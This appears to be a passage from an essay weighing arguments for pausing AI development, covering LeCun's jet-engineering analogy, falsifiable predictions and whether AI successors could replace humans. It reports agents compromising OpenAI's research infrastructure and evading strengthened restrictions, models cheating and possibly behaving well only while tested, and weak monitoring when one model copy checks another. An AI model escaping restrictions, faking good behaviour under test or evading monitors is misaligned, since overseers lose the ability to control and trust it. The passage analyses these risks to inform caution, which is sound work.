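Pensioners are a better counterexample. Most of them do no paid work, yet in rich countries they have incomes, property and a great deal of political influence. They keep these because they vote in large numbers and because younger people expect to grow old. The people in charge of an automated economy need not expect to lose their own jobs to AI, but voting could still protect people if they wrote their claims into law while their work was still needed. If AI spread slowly, they would have decades to do this. Of the four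 disanalogies, this one has the least direct evidence, because no country has come close to running without its people's work.

### Learning from failures that people survive

Engineers made most earlier machines safe by finding out why they failed and building better ones. Yann LeCun expects the same of AI. In a 2024 post, he compared calls to work urgently on controlling superhuman AI to someone in 1925 demanding that engineers make transatlantic jets safe, before anyone had invented the turbojet. Twin-engine jets now carry people halfway round the world very safely thanks to decades of careful engineering, with no special recipe for safety worked out in advance.

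LeCun is right that jets became safe this way, despite terrible failures. Two Comets, the first jet airliners, broke up over the Mediterranean in 1954 and killed 56 people. Investigators put another Comet in a tank of water, filled and emptied the cabin to imitate thousands of flights, and found that the metal tore through fatigue. Engineers then redesigned the aircraft. LeCun also said in 2024 that nobody had even a hint of a design for a system smarter than a house cat. That claim is out of date, since there are now agents powerful enough to study, but his point about engineering does not depend on it.

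OpenAI's experience in 2026 partly supports him. On 20 July the company shut down part of its training system after finding that agents had compromised its research infrastructure, then restored it with tighter restrictions. It later paused some training for two weeks to strengthen its safeguards. Since the September failure, according to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, its most advanced models have trained without live internet access, and a central system can stop a job's output within 35 seconds of an order. This is how trial and error should work, but the September agent got past restrictions that the company had strengthened that summer, so the first repairs had not been enough.

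The repairs delayed research less than one might expect. In the week after OpenAI placed extra restrictions on its Astra model in August, the computing power used for training runs on models of that class fell by 59%. Researchers made up about 85% of the loss by switching to other models. People who want AI to advance quickly can take this as evidence that caution delays research little, but it also means that restricting one model did little to bring about the general slowdown that others want.

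Jet engines had three properties that made them well suited to trial and error, and advanced AI may lack all three. First, an engine behaves the same way on a test stand as in the air, so engineers can deliberately blow off a blade and see what would happen in flight. A capable AI agent might work out that it is being tested and behave well until it has a real opportunity to misbehave, so good test results would be weaker evidence of how it will act outside the test.

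Engines also tend to fail separately. Suppose each engine on a two-engine jet has a 1 in 100,000 chance of failing in a given hour. If the failures are independent, both engines will fail in the same hour about once in 10 billion hours. But if just 1% of failures come from something that stops both engines, such as contaminated fuel, both will fail about once in 10 million hours, a thousand times as often. Using one copy of an AI model to check another is like running two engines on the same fuel, which is why the Cooperative AI Foundation's advice about different models matters.

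Finally, even the worst air crash leaves people alive to investigate it. Suppose engineers need to learn from 20 serious failures before a technology is safe, and each has a 1% chance of being impossible to recover from. The chance of getting through all 20 is 0.99²⁰, or 82%. If the risk per failure is 10%, the chance of getting through them all drops to 12%. The argument therefore requires only that the risk per failure be more than tiny, or that engineers need many failures to learn from, rather than that the first serious failure be fatal.

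LeCun can reply that systems will improve gradually, so people will learn from weak agents before they build strong ones. This has been true so far, and it is the best reason to expect trial and error to keep working. But it depends on the lessons carrying over from one generation to the next and on people having time to learn them, and LeCun himself says that jets took decades. OpenAI wants developers to write *safety cases*, structured arguments from evidence used in the aviation and nuclear industries, before they continue the most advanced training. But in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* the company concedes that it will struggle to make them as rigorous as in those industries, because new and complex behaviour emerges at each level of capability.

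### Evidence that would count either way

*But AI is Different*, a short anonymous forum essay from 2026, makes a more general objection. It describes a pattern in debates about AI risk. When someone offers a historical reason for calm, such as rulers having controlled coerced populations for thousands of years, others reply that the comparison fails because a superintelligence would be more capable and more alien than any population. The author thinks people can dismiss any precedent this way, because the system they imagine is vague enough to differ from past cases in whatever way suits their argument, and no observation of present-day AI can refute them. The author adds that historians still argue about what ended slavery, even with the archives, so predictions about an unprecedented machine should be even less reliable.

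The complaint is fair when people use superintelligence as an answer to everything. But it applies to both sides, as a commenter under the essay points out (the account identifies itself as an AI agent). If nobody can reliably predict how an unprecedented system will behave, nobody can reliably predict that it will behave like past technologies. Another commenter suggests using history for some questions and not others. Past technologies are a good guide to how fast AI will spread. Electricity didn't replace human thinking, but that is weak evidence that AI won't, because electricity had no obvious way to do so.

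The better answer to the essay is to say in advance what would count as evidence. For the four disanalogies, this might include:

| Disanalogy | Would support it | Would weaken it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Agents choose their own actions | More capable models cheat more, or hide it better | Each generation cheats less, even when it has no sign of being watched |
| AI speeds up its own development | New generations arrive faster without extra computing power | Progress slows to its old pace although agents do most of the research |
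| People lose their leverage | Governments funded mainly by AI companies give citizens less say | A country automates most work and its citizens keep their income and power |
| Serious errors can't be undone | Agents keep running for days after their developers try to stop them | Developers repeatedly contain much stronger agents that are trying to get out |

On the first, the evidence from 2026 is mixed. Rogero finds that cheating is becoming more sophisticated, but one of Vaid's newest models hardly cheated. On the second, the evidence supports the disanalogy more than it did a year ago. The essay's evidence against self-improvement is that no firm fires its programmers to buy computing power, but OpenAI's staff, who would give up 40% of a team for better agents, seem to be moving in that direction. There is almost no evidence on the third.

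The fourth is the hardest to test, because the only conclusive proof would be a disaster. This is awkward for those who worry about AI, but it doesn't make them dishonest. People who warned of nuclear war had the same problem, and they could still learn from false alarms and near misses. *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, a critique of Narayanan and Kapoor from the AI Futures Project (which published *AI 2027*), makes a related point when it rejects putting some risks in a separate "speculative" category and giving them less attention. Rejecting the category does not settle how much attention each risk deserves, so those who warn of irreversible failure should still give their critics examples of smaller failures they expect to see first.

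### Whose survival counts

Another argument against pausing AI is that, although AI might end the human species, technology has always destroyed what people thought of as the world. Farming ended the world of Europe's foragers, but humanity went on because the world was larger than their way of life. Proponents argue that the world is also larger than the human species. They think future AI systems may be conscious beings whose lives matter as much as human ones, so a future in which these systems flourish would not be a catastrophe even if they replaced people. Proponents need not want a violent takeover, and may expect people and AI to live together peacefully.

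*Matthew Barnett's Shortform* defends the moral claim behind this. Barnett, who co-founded a company that aims to automate all work, considers it "largely arbitrary and baseless" to favour human values over those of AI systems. He says he respects the rights of many people whose values he dislikes, and would extend the same respect to an advanced AI. He also doubts that people are kinder by nature than an AI would be.

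This position is consistent, and some of it is hard to dismiss. If AI systems can suffer or enjoy their lives, it would be wrong to ignore that just because they are not human. But this defense of replacement depends on widening the group whose survival counts. The argument from technological history began with the claim that *humans* have survived by using new tools. If the survivors can be AI systems instead, the argument no longer implies that the people who adopt the technology, or their children, will be among them. The farmers could have made the same argument to the foragers, most of whom would have had good reason to reject it.

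It also relies on AI systems having experiences, and nobody knows whether they do. If they don't, a world with only AI systems in it would have nobody whose life could go well. Even if they do, the systems that replaced people might have been built to win an economic or military contest, and their lives might be miserable or empty.

Supporters of this view add that simple economic models predict growth ten or more times as fast as today's if AI can replace human labour. Pausing AI would then be like pausing electricity in 1880, because most other progress would depend on AI. In the formula from the start, faster growth makes the yearly benefit *b* much larger, so each year of delay gives up more. But if the disaster would also end that growth, the loss *L* rises in proportion, so faster growth alone does not change the threshold for a worthwhile delay.

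Counting AI successors does change it, by making *L* smaller. If they would carry on everything of value, then on this view little would be lost if humans went extinct, and almost no delay would be worthwhile. People who are less sure of that can agree that such beings would matter and still see no need to hurry. A delay would postpone the AI successors' lives by a few years, and researchers could use the time to find out whether the systems can feel anything.
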